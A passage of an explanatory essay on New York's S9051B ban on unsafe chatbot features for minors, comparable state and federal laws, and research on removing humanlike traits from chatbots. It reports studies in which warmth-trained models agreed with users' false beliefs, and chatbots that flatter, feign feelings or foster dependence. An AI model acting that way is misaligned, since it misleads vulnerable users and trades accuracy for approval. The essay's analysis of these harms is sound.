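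Until more detailed rules apply, a company that checks ages must offer more than one way to do it. It can't accept a user's word that they are an adult, though it can accept their word that they are a child. The text also lets a company remove the twelve features for everyone instead of checking ages, though some news reports said every company must verify them. A company that sells coding help might prefer to remove the features, but a companion app would lose most of its product.

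The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, along with damages, the company's profits from the violation and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The law doesn't define a single violation. If an app broke the rules with 10,000 children, the maximum would depend on how a court counted:

one violation per child: 10,000 × $25,000 = $250 million

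20 unlawful messages per child: 10,000 × 20 × $25,000 = $5 billion

A judge would probably order much less, but even the first figure would concern a large company. Losing an algorithm could hurt the company more than a fine if that algorithm keeps customers talking.

### What the legislature dropped

The bill began in January 2026 as the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), which differed from the final law in several ways.

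| Subject | First draft | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | No "I", "my" or "me" to describe the chatbot | No rule |
| Flattery | Illegal if it takes priority over the user's safety | Illegal |
| Serious physical harm to others | Chatbot may not promote or facilitate it | No rule |
| Who can sue | Anyone injured by a violation, and the attorney general | The attorney general |
| Self-harm after a chatbot encouraged it | Court presumes the chatbot contributed, unless the company proves otherwise | No rule |
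| Single-purpose research or technical tools | No exemption | Exempt |

The Business Council pointed out that the pronoun ban would have made it illegal for a shopping chatbot to say "I found three options for you". Dropping the ban was sensible, since a chatbot's pronouns have probably led few children to become attached to it. The New York State Senate's amended version, which removed the pronoun ban, also removed private lawsuits and extended the ban on flattery to cases where nobody's safety is at stake.

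Removing the right to sue under the law matters more. Under the first draft, injured people could have sought punitive damages, and the presumption would have spared families from having to prove that the chatbot contributed to a death, the hardest part of cases like those against OpenAI and Character.AI. Families can still sue under general law, but they have to prove causation. The Business Council had argued that only the attorney general should enforce the law, and lawmakers made that change.

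Enforcement now depends on how much time and money the attorney general's office gives it. Attorney General Letitia James has reason to care about enforcement because she helped write the bill.

### Why sponsors wanted it, and why businesses didn't

State Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the bill. In the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*, Gonzalez said companion chatbots were endangering young people and that delay would leave more of them open to exploitation. At the signing, Hochul described a letter from a California mother whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot.

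Supporters also cited how common these products are. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) cites Common Sense Media's finding that 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. A RAND study asked a narrower question and found that 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had turned to chatbots for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. These figures show that many young people could be exposed to the features but don't measure how many are harmed by them.

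CCIA asked Hochul to veto the bill. Some of its complaints were out of date because it quoted wording on flattery that lawmakers had already changed. It also wanted the age limit lowered to 13, in line with federal children's privacy law, arguing that a 16-year-old doing research needs more freedom than a seven-year-old. A 16-year-old does need more freedom for research, but none of the twelve bans prevents looking up a fact, and teenagers are the most likely to want a romantic relationship with a chatbot.

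Its warning that minors would move to unregulated foreign apps is more persuasive. A teenager who loses a companion on a well-known app can find another in minutes, and a small developer abroad may not fear enforcement by New York's attorney general. The law will probably do more to reduce the number of children who drift into a relationship with a homework assistant than the number who go looking for a chatbot companion.

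Critics outside the industry also worry that the law is vague. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told the Associated Press it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins", as ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports. Companies had only about two months between the law's signing and the date it took effect to decide where that line falls.

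### Free speech and age checks

No one appears to have sued over S9051B yet, but free-speech groups have already made the argument challengers would use. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) argues that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output because it protects the developer who designed the chatbot and the user who prompts it. On that view, a state that forbids chatbots from offering opinions is restricting speech because of its content, which American courts rarely allow.

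New York could reply that it regulates a product's design, not the ideas it expresses. The essay example partly supports this, because the student can still learn that the second paragraph is weak. The argument also works for fake typing indicators and stored confidences, but it works less well for opinions and flattery, which nobody can identify without reading the words. In the Garcia case, Judge Conway declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech, but no higher court has settled the question.

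In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children. In 2025 it upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check ages, partly because children have no right to see that material. New York's ban on sexual content is close to the Texas law, but its ban on opinions looks more like the video-game law. If a court struck down one of New York's twelve bans, the others could survive, because the law makes its parts separable.

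Privacy groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation have long objected that age checks make adults hand over sensitive information to speak or read online. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord said that a breach at a contractor might have exposed about 70,000 users' identity documents, which the contractor had used to review appeals about age.

New York requires companies to delete the information immediately after a check, which would limit such leaks if companies comply. It also requires them to offer at least one method that either doesn't rely on government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. The "or" weakens this protection, because a company could comply by offering only an identity document check and a face scan. An adult who wanted to discuss a drinking problem anonymously would then have no way to do so.

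NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, is already challenging two related New York laws in court. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) announced a suit on 13 November against a law that requires warning messages on social media. *NetChoice sues to block New York's social media feed rules* (2026) describes a second suit, against rules on children's social media feeds that take effect on 25 January.

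The second suit matters here because S9051B takes its age-check methods from the same part of New York law. But a victory for NetChoice wouldn't necessarily free chatbot companies from checking ages, because S9051B has its own temporary standards for any period when the age-check rules aren't in effect. Those standards will apply from the start, since the ban begins more than three weeks before the rules do.

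### Washington, Connecticut and the other states

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the twelve state laws that existed before Hochul signed S9051B. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require providers to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Most do not come close to banning opinions or flattery.

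Washington has the strongest rule on chatbots claiming to be human. Companies must prevent a chatbot from expressly presenting itself as human to any user, while several other states require this only for minors. The rule protects adults who sincerely ask whether they're talking to a human, which California's SB 243 doesn't, and it needs no age check. In New York, an adult who passes the age check loses all of S9051B's protection. Washington's rule covers only express claims, however, so it doesn't stop a chatbot from using a human name or sighing.

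Washington also has rules against manipulative engagement with minors. Laws of this kind generally require "reasonable measures" against emotional manipulation and against techniques, such as points or rewards, that keep children talking. They describe the commercial tactic more directly than New York's guardrail rule does, and they leave companies more room for mistakes.

Connecticut forbids companies from offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions, including most offers of mental health services. Tobey and colleagues found that Connecticut's list of harmful interactions is broader than those of the other states.

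Suppose a company trains its chatbot carefully, but the chatbot still tells one 14-year-old not to talk to her parents about her depression. Where the law requires reasonable measures, that training is a good defence. New York's law doesn't mention such a defence, though the company could argue that a single mistake isn't a "design feature". In Connecticut, the company might have broken the law before the conversation, if it could have foreseen that the chatbot was capable of saying this.

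Connecticut's test rewards companies for caution before launch, when it does the most good. But language models can produce almost anything with enough prompting, so the test's effect depends heavily on how likely a failure must be before a court calls it foreseeable. Thorough testing also creates evidence of what a company could foresee. Courts would need to treat published audits as notice to all companies, or those that avoid testing would have an advantage.

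States also differ on when protections for minors apply. Most of the twelve laws apply them when a company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a child. Colorado requires commercially reasonable efforts to estimate users' ages, and Georgia requires them where the risk of sexually explicit content justifies it. New York's new law goes further than either by treating every user whose age hasn't been checked as a child.

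### The GUARD Act and Congress

A federal law could replace some of this patchwork. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. The original bill would ban companion chatbots for minors, require companies to check the age of every chatbot user, and make chatbots disclose that they aren't human at the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes. Companies whose chatbots solicit sexual conduct from minors or encourage suicide could be fined up to $100,000.

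The GUARD Act is simpler than New York's law because it bans a type of product for children instead of regulating individual sentences. A 15-year-old could still ask a homework assistant for its opinion of an essay, provided the assistant didn't count as a companion. But that distinction is hard to draw when ChatGPT can act as either. Age checks would also be harder to avoid, since making a chatbot less humanlike wouldn't exempt a company from them. Senator Jon Husted's bill, the CHAT Act, would instead let minors use companions with a parent's consent, which would protect them less if the parent doesn't understand what they are approving.

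Congress had passed neither bill when Hochul signed S9051B, and the Associated Press described Congress that day as doing little to regulate AI. President Trump has warned states against regulating AI. In a December 2025 executive order, he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws but told officials not to recommend that Congress override state protections for children. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, two days after New York's ban is due to begin, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

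## The proposal to remove humanlike traits altogether

New York's legislature dropped its plan to stop chatbots from calling themselves "I", but some researchers have wanted such a rule for decades, covering adults as well as children. In the strong form of the proposal, a chatbot has no human name, face or voice, never uses "I", and expresses no feelings, opinions or interest in the user. It still answers in ordinary sentences.

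A weaker version of the proposal removes only claims to an inner life or a human past, such as "I missed you" or "when I was little". Another allows a humanlike trait only where it serves the task. For example, a satnav could read directions aloud, but not sigh when the driver misses a turning.

### From the case against "I" to "Mirages"

The American computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued in 1993, when few programs could hold a conversation, that computers should not call themselves "I". He also objected to saying that computers "know", "think" or "understand". As Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky recount in *HumT DumT* (2025), he feared that such language would mislead and confuse people and undermine their sense of humanity. They cite his example of a quiz's opening screen, where "Hi! I am going to ask you some questions" could become "You will be answering some questions" or simply "This is a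 multiple choice exercise".

Removing the word "I" does not make the quiz worse. A modern chatbot has more use for the word, for instance when it has to admit that it misread a question. "The question was misread" leaves it unclear who made the mistake.

*Mirages* (Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2023) extended the case to newer systems and argued against "gratuitous" humanlike features. In one example, a user asks a chatbot whether it loves the feeling of sun on its skin, and it replies, "As an AI language model, I don't have a physical form". The paper rewrites this as "Generative language models do not have a physical form". The original reply was already an honest denial, so the rewrite protects people only from whatever the word "I" suggests on its own.

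Abercrombie and colleagues don't demand that humanlike traits be removed from every system. They see little harm in someone shouting at a robot vacuum cleaner, and worry more about systems sold as empathetic or as oracles of all knowledge. They also repeat a 2017 recommendation by Wilson and Moore that developers should give machines voices that people recognise as non-human. Wilson and Moore noticed that fictional robots and aliens have creaks, echoes or breathiness added to their voices to suit the character, while real devices always sound like people. The salon employee who answered Google Duplex would have known from a slightly robotic voice that a machine was calling, even if she had missed a notice at the start. Such a voice would have to stay clear enough for people who are hard of hearing, and changing the voice doesn't make text less humanlike.

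Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) were less opposed to humanlike design. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a long analysis written mostly at Google DeepMind and Google Research, they accept that human likeness is beneficial in some cases. They ask that relationships with assistants preserve people's autonomy and don't rest on "unwarranted emotional entanglement or material dependence". The aim is reasonable, but "unwarranted" leaves a lot of room for interpretation by companies that sell assistants.

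*A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) reviews ethical work on humanlike chatbots published since 2021. The search found 22 suitable studies, 17 of them from 2025. Most of this work is about risks, but the reviewers conclude that it doesn't support a verdict for or against humanlike design as a whole. They find a rough hierarchy in which simple features that make a chatbot easier to use may be tolerable, while simulated expertise, empathy or friendship needs much more justification. The review probably overrepresents critics, because it only included studies with ethical analysis, and marketing research that reports benefits rarely has any.

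### What developers would have to remove

The word "I" would be one of the easier humanlike traits to remove. For *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025), Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues asked 350 people in the United States to rewrite chatbот replies to seem less human. Two people judged each of the 700 replies in the sample, and at least one of the two found something humanlike in about 80% of the replies.

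People deleted apologies, opinions, follow-up questions and advice. Some cut explanations nobody had asked for, because long answers seemed to show thinking. Others corrected spelling and arithmetic because mistakes seemed human. The team used these edits and earlier research to list 28 types of change.

A chatbot that followed the whole list would often be less useful, since someone who asks which of two flats to rent wants advice. Some edits also failed to remove the humanlike trait. One chatbot had claimed to have been "a young teenager from 2008 to 2012", and a participant changed this to "a young AI", which still implies that the software was once young. The researchers didn't test whether the edited replies changed how other people saw the chatbot. Perceptions may also shift without any edits. One participant marked "Great!" as humanlike but added that it no longer seemed very human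 because so many chatbots now open this way.

Developers would also have to check more than the first reply. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* reports on 960 five-turn conversations with each of four models from 2024, with a language model playing the user. For nine of the 14 humanlike behaviours the researchers tracked, at least half of the first appearances came after the first reply. Once a model had shown one such behaviour, its next reply was more likely to show others. These behaviours were most common when the simulated user wanted friendship, so a test limited to requests for travel plans would miss many of them.

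The same researchers tested whether an instruction could make a chatbot seem less human. They told one version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to show many of the behaviours and another to show few, and 1,101 people each talked to one of them for 10 to 20 minutes. On a five-point scale of human likeness, the first version averaged 4 and the second 3.25. The instruction made a clear difference, but even the second version scored above the middle of the scale.

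### Deceiving people who know it is a machine

The argument from deception is that a chatbot's talk of feelings gives some people false beliefs, which the company profits from and could easily prevent. If it is wrong to profit from such beliefs, the company should stop the chatbot from talking about feelings.

Most users know they are talking to software, so defenders of humanlike traits usually reply that hardly anyone is fooled. But people can know this and still be wrong about what the software is like. A Replika user may know that the companion is an AI and yet believe that it worries about them at night.

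In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) compare the impression that a chatbot has a mind to seeing faces in clouds. They call it linguistic pareidolia. Fluent, responsive text creates the impression, and knowing that a computer wrote the text may not be enough to dispel it. But people can have the impression without believing it, just as they can see a face in a cloud without trying to talk to it. The comparison supports removing humanlike traits only where people act on the impression, for example by staying up late so that a companion chatbot won't be lonely.

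Ethicists disagree about whether to call this deception. According to Ferrario and colleagues, Marchegiani argues that deception may require an intention to mislead, and that the better objection is to the false beliefs themselves and their effect on people's autonomy. Others compare chatbots to fiction, which doesn't deceive people who knowingly take part in it.

The comparison with fiction works well for a user who asks for a jealous vampire, but not for a homework assistant that mentions, unprompted, that it was nervous about a question, because the pupil never agreed to a story. It also fits poorly when the company uses the story to make a sale, since people who enjoy a character's pretend feelings would object to those feelings being used to get real money from them.

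None of this gives much reason to remove "I" from what chatbots say. *Mirages* cites philosophers who hold that the word can refer only to people, which would make every "I" from a chatbot a small false claim. But a sign on a broken lift can read "I'm out of order" without making anyone think the lift is a person.

### Misplaced trust

Critics also argue that humanlike traits make people trust a chatbot more, whether or not its answers are right. *Mirages* cites a 2023 study by Chiesurin and colleagues in which very natural-sounding replies led people to trust answers without good reason. A 2025 meta-analysis by Stefanie Klein, which Ferrario and colleagues summarise, found that, on average, humanlike cues in text chatbots have a small positive effect on people's social responses, including trust.

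A mechanical tone can also earn too much trust, which is a problem for the strong proposal. The participants in *Dehumanizing Machines* saw errors as a human trait, which suggests that they expected machines to be right. People may therefore trust a chatbot more when it sounds like a machine, even if it makes just as many mistakes. The proposal would also remove useful humanlike phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". Replacing them with a number might not satisfy the critics either, since some participants thought that even "Confidence: 100%" made a chatbot seem able to doubt. Developers who want people to trust a chatbot the right amount should keep such phrases and make sure they are accurate.

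### What training for warmth does to accuracy

Misplaced trust does more harm if the traits that attract it also make the answers worse. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether warmth has this effect on five models, including GPT-4o. They instructed GPT-4o to make the chatbot's replies in 1,617 real conversations warmer without changing the content. Then they trained each model on the rewritten replies and compared it with the original.

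| Type of question | Average rise in error rate after training for warmth |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 percentage points |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| General trivia | 4.9 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |

The original models had been wrong between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the test. The average rise was 7.4 points. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is above all four averages in the table and presumably describes particular models and conditions.)

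The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. This is especially bad for a companion chatbot, whose users often arrive upset and looking for agreement. When asked whether coughing can prevent a heart attack, most models reply that this is a hoax, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response", according to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026).

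Any retraining can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the five models on cold, concise versions of the same replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, so retraining itself is unlikely to have caused the warm models' errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge, except that the smallest did worse on general knowledge. A company that relied on those tests could easily release a warm model without noticing the damage.

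The experiment is good evidence against careless training for warmth, but it doesn't show that kindness and accuracy are incompatible. The warm style combined empathy and informality with validating language, so the models may have learned to agree with people as well as to be kind. Simply instructing a model to be warm had smaller and less consistent effects. Companies may also have better methods than the study's. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, though they haven't shown that this works.

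A ban on names and pronouns wouldn't address sycophancy, because a nameless chatbot that never used "I" could still agree with everything the user believed.

### Dependence and comfort

The argument from dependence is that a chatbot that acts like a friend gives people a reason to keep coming back, and some come to rely on it at the expense of their relationships with other people. Removing the friendly behaviour should therefore protect them.

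But the friendly behaviour also helps to comfort people, as the loneliness experiments suggested. *Mirages* itself cites a theory that lonely people are more likely to humanise objects because they need company. If that is right, the people who would gain most from a kind chatbot are also the most likely to see a person in it, and no setting would give them only the benefit.

Removing only a chatbot's claims to have feelings might still help. "I was worried about you all week" comforts the user but also makes them responsible for the chatbot's supposed feelings, a burden that some of Chen and Hiniker's participants had taken on. "That sounds like an exhausting week" offers comfort without that burden, so a chatbot limited to statements of this kind would probably preserve most of the comfort.

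That claim is only probable. Testing it would require a long experiment, and there doesn't seem to be one. Only six of the 22 studies in Ferrario and colleagues' review were empirical. Those six used methods such as interviews, workshops and reactions to written scenarios, which are poorly suited to showing how dependence develops over months.

### Whether users want humanlike replies

Companies often defend humanlike design as easier to use, since everyone already knows how to talk to a person. *Listening to the Voices* (Mildner, Bartl and colleagues, 2024) summarises research that partly supports this. Humanlike design can make people more willing to accept a technology and can improve their experience of it, but it also leads them to expect too much. In one experiment the paper cites, people found a humanlike device more engaging than a plain smart speaker but took 10% longer to finish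 tasks with it.

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky tested what people prefer in text. Their measure uses GPT-2, an old language model, to estimate whether a sentence is more likely to follow "he said" or "she said" than "it said":

humanlike tone = log [ P(he or she said the text) / P(it said the text) ]

On the measure of how humanlike a text is, "Hello!" scores above zero and computer code scores below zero. The researchers applied the measure to more than 400,000 examples from five collections in which people had chosen between two replies. In all five, the preferred replies were less humanlike on average. Greetings were the exception, as people seemed to like a friendlier tone in them.

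Even in the collection with the largest gap, preferred replies were only about 4% less humanlike than rejected ones. Many pairs also came from different models, and a weak model may be both chattier and worse. When one user asked a chatbot's age, the losing reply was "i am 30 years old". People may have rejected it because it was absurd, regardless of its tone.

In a fairer test, Cheng and colleagues trained a version of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct to sound less human, then showed people its replies to 500 prompts alongside the original model's. People preferred the less humanlike reply for 40% of the prompts and the original for 36%, a difference that chance could explain. Some liked the original's friendliness, while others found the less humanlike replies more informative. One person objected to an AI implying that it was sorry "since they do not feel things".

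For ordinary questions, then, companies can't credibly claim that customers insist on humanlike text. But the people in these studies judged single replies and didn't decide whether to come back the next day. The ChatGPT trial suggested that an expressive voice keeps people talking a little longer, so a company could earn more by offering a humanlike chatbot even if its customers have no strong preference for one.

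The measure also gives some support to the complaints about Siri and Alexa. More humanlike replies more closely resembled text that the model associated with women and people of low status.

### Adults' choice and the habit of seeing minds

Adults who want a chatbot with a name and a personality have a strong and reasonable objection to a ban on offering one. Their objection is weak if chatbots are only plain by default and users can change that, as they can change ChatGPT's personality.

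Another objection is that removal is pointless because people humanise everything. Freire and colleagues cite an experiment in which the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving triangles and circles. The viewers described a chase, with fear and an escape. If a triangle can seem frightened, a chatbot will seem to have feelings whatever its makers do.

This shows that removing humanlike traits can't work completely, but the Gemini experiment shows that it can work in part, and a partial measure can still be useful. The objection most weakens the strong form of the proposal, because each further deletion makes the chatbot more awkward while people still see some kind of mind in it.

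### Reactions that fit what the system is

The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeff Sebo propose a different standard, the emotional alignment design policy. Under it, a system should evoke emotional reactions that fit its capacities and its moral status (how much its interests, if it has any, matter morally). A design can fail by making people care more or less than the system warrants, or by evoking the wrong kind of emotion.

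If today's chatbots feel nothing, a companion that makes people grieve provokes more emotion than it should, and Schwitzgebel and Sebo's policy supports removing its talk of heartbreak. But the same policy would rule out a flat, metallic voice for a future system that could suffer, because the voice would make the system easier to mistreat. The proposal to remove all humanlike traits treats human likeness itself as the error, whereas Schwitzgebel and Sebo object to any design that makes people care more or less about a system than its moral status warrants.

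Their view also counts against scripted denials. A chatbot trained always to reply "I have no feelings" would keep giving that reply even if a later version did have feelings, so users couldn't tell from the denial whether it was true. *Mirages* treats the question of whether chatbots have feelings as settled, since its rewritten reply states that language models have no personal experience or emotions. Suleyman also treats it as settled, but Anthropic doesn't.

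Freire and colleagues raise the problem of how to apply the policy while a system's moral status is uncertain. Designers can't evoke exactly the right reaction if nobody knows what it is, but they can avoid reactions that would be wrong on nearly any view, such as a user's fear that a companion chatbot will die if they cancel a subscription. They can also have the chatbot discuss the uncertainty when someone asks, but not bring it up to seem interesting.

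Commercial incentives can favor either keeping humanlike traits or removing them. A companion app gains when its chatbot seems to feel more than it does, while a company that runs millions of copies of a model for office work would gain if nobody wondered whether the model felt anything.

### One reply at three levels

Suppose a tenant in England writes that their landlord has texted them to be out by Friday. The tenant feels sick about it and thinks the landlord is allowed to do this because the rent is overdue. Warm models handled this combination of distress and a false belief worst. The three invented replies below all contain the same legal fact.

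| Reply | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| "Oh no, my heart sank when I read that. I nearly lost my own flat once. She generally needs a court order to evict you, but I'll be here all night if you want to talk." | It may feel like talking to a friend. | It invents a feeling and a past, and offers company to someone who needs housing advice before Friday. |
| "That's a frightening text to get, but I don't think she can make you leave by Friday. In England a landlord generally needs a court order to evict a tenant. Would you like help writing back?" | It acknowledges the fear, corrects the belief and presents the answer as a judgment. | "I don't think" may suggest a mind to some people, and the question prolongs the chat a little. |
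| "A landlord in England generally needs a court order to evict a tenant. Rent arrears do not change this. Citizens Advice offers free help." | It is the quickest to read and makes no claim about the chatbot. | It ignores the distress and sounds certain, although different rules may apply if the person is a lodger. |

The second reply is the best for most people. The third would come close if it began with "That's a frightening text to get", which describes the tenant's situation and claims nothing about the chatbot. Many participants in *Dehumanizing Machines* would have deleted that sentence as empathy, but it wouldn't mislead anyone. The third reply could also add "this may not apply to lodgers", which explains the uncertainty better than the second reply's "I don't think". A careful writer can therefore meet most of the strong proposal's demands without being cold. A language model that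 had to do so in every conversation would often write stiff, evasive sentences, and the user would gain very little from the missing "I".

### Which traits should go

The case for removal is strongest for a chatbot's unrequested claims to have feelings, needs or a human past. These claims can give people false beliefs and a sense of obligation, and the chatbot's first reply to the tenant would be better without them. The case is equally strong for posing as a therapist or another expert, where misplaced trust can do the most damage. There is a good case for an exception when an adult asks for a fictional character, as long as the chatbot drops the character when the user sincerely asks what it is and doesn't use the character to sell anything.

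A human name or voice misleads people most when they didn't choose to talk to a chatbot, so a recognisably artificial voice is a good idea for phone calls to strangers. The name "Emma" is less misleading to someone who picked it from a menu, and the better objection there is to making every assistant female by default.

Chatbots should remain warm, but companies should have to show that added warmth doesn't make them more likely to endorse users' mistakes. Before releasing a friendlier version, a company could test it on messages in which sad users express false beliefs, and hold the release if it agrees with them more often than the old version did.

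The arguments hardly apply to a chatbot's use of "I". Shneiderman's objection was reasonable when a computer's "I" was new and might confuse people, but hundreds of millions of people now read the word from chatbots every week, and most of them know that a program wrote it.
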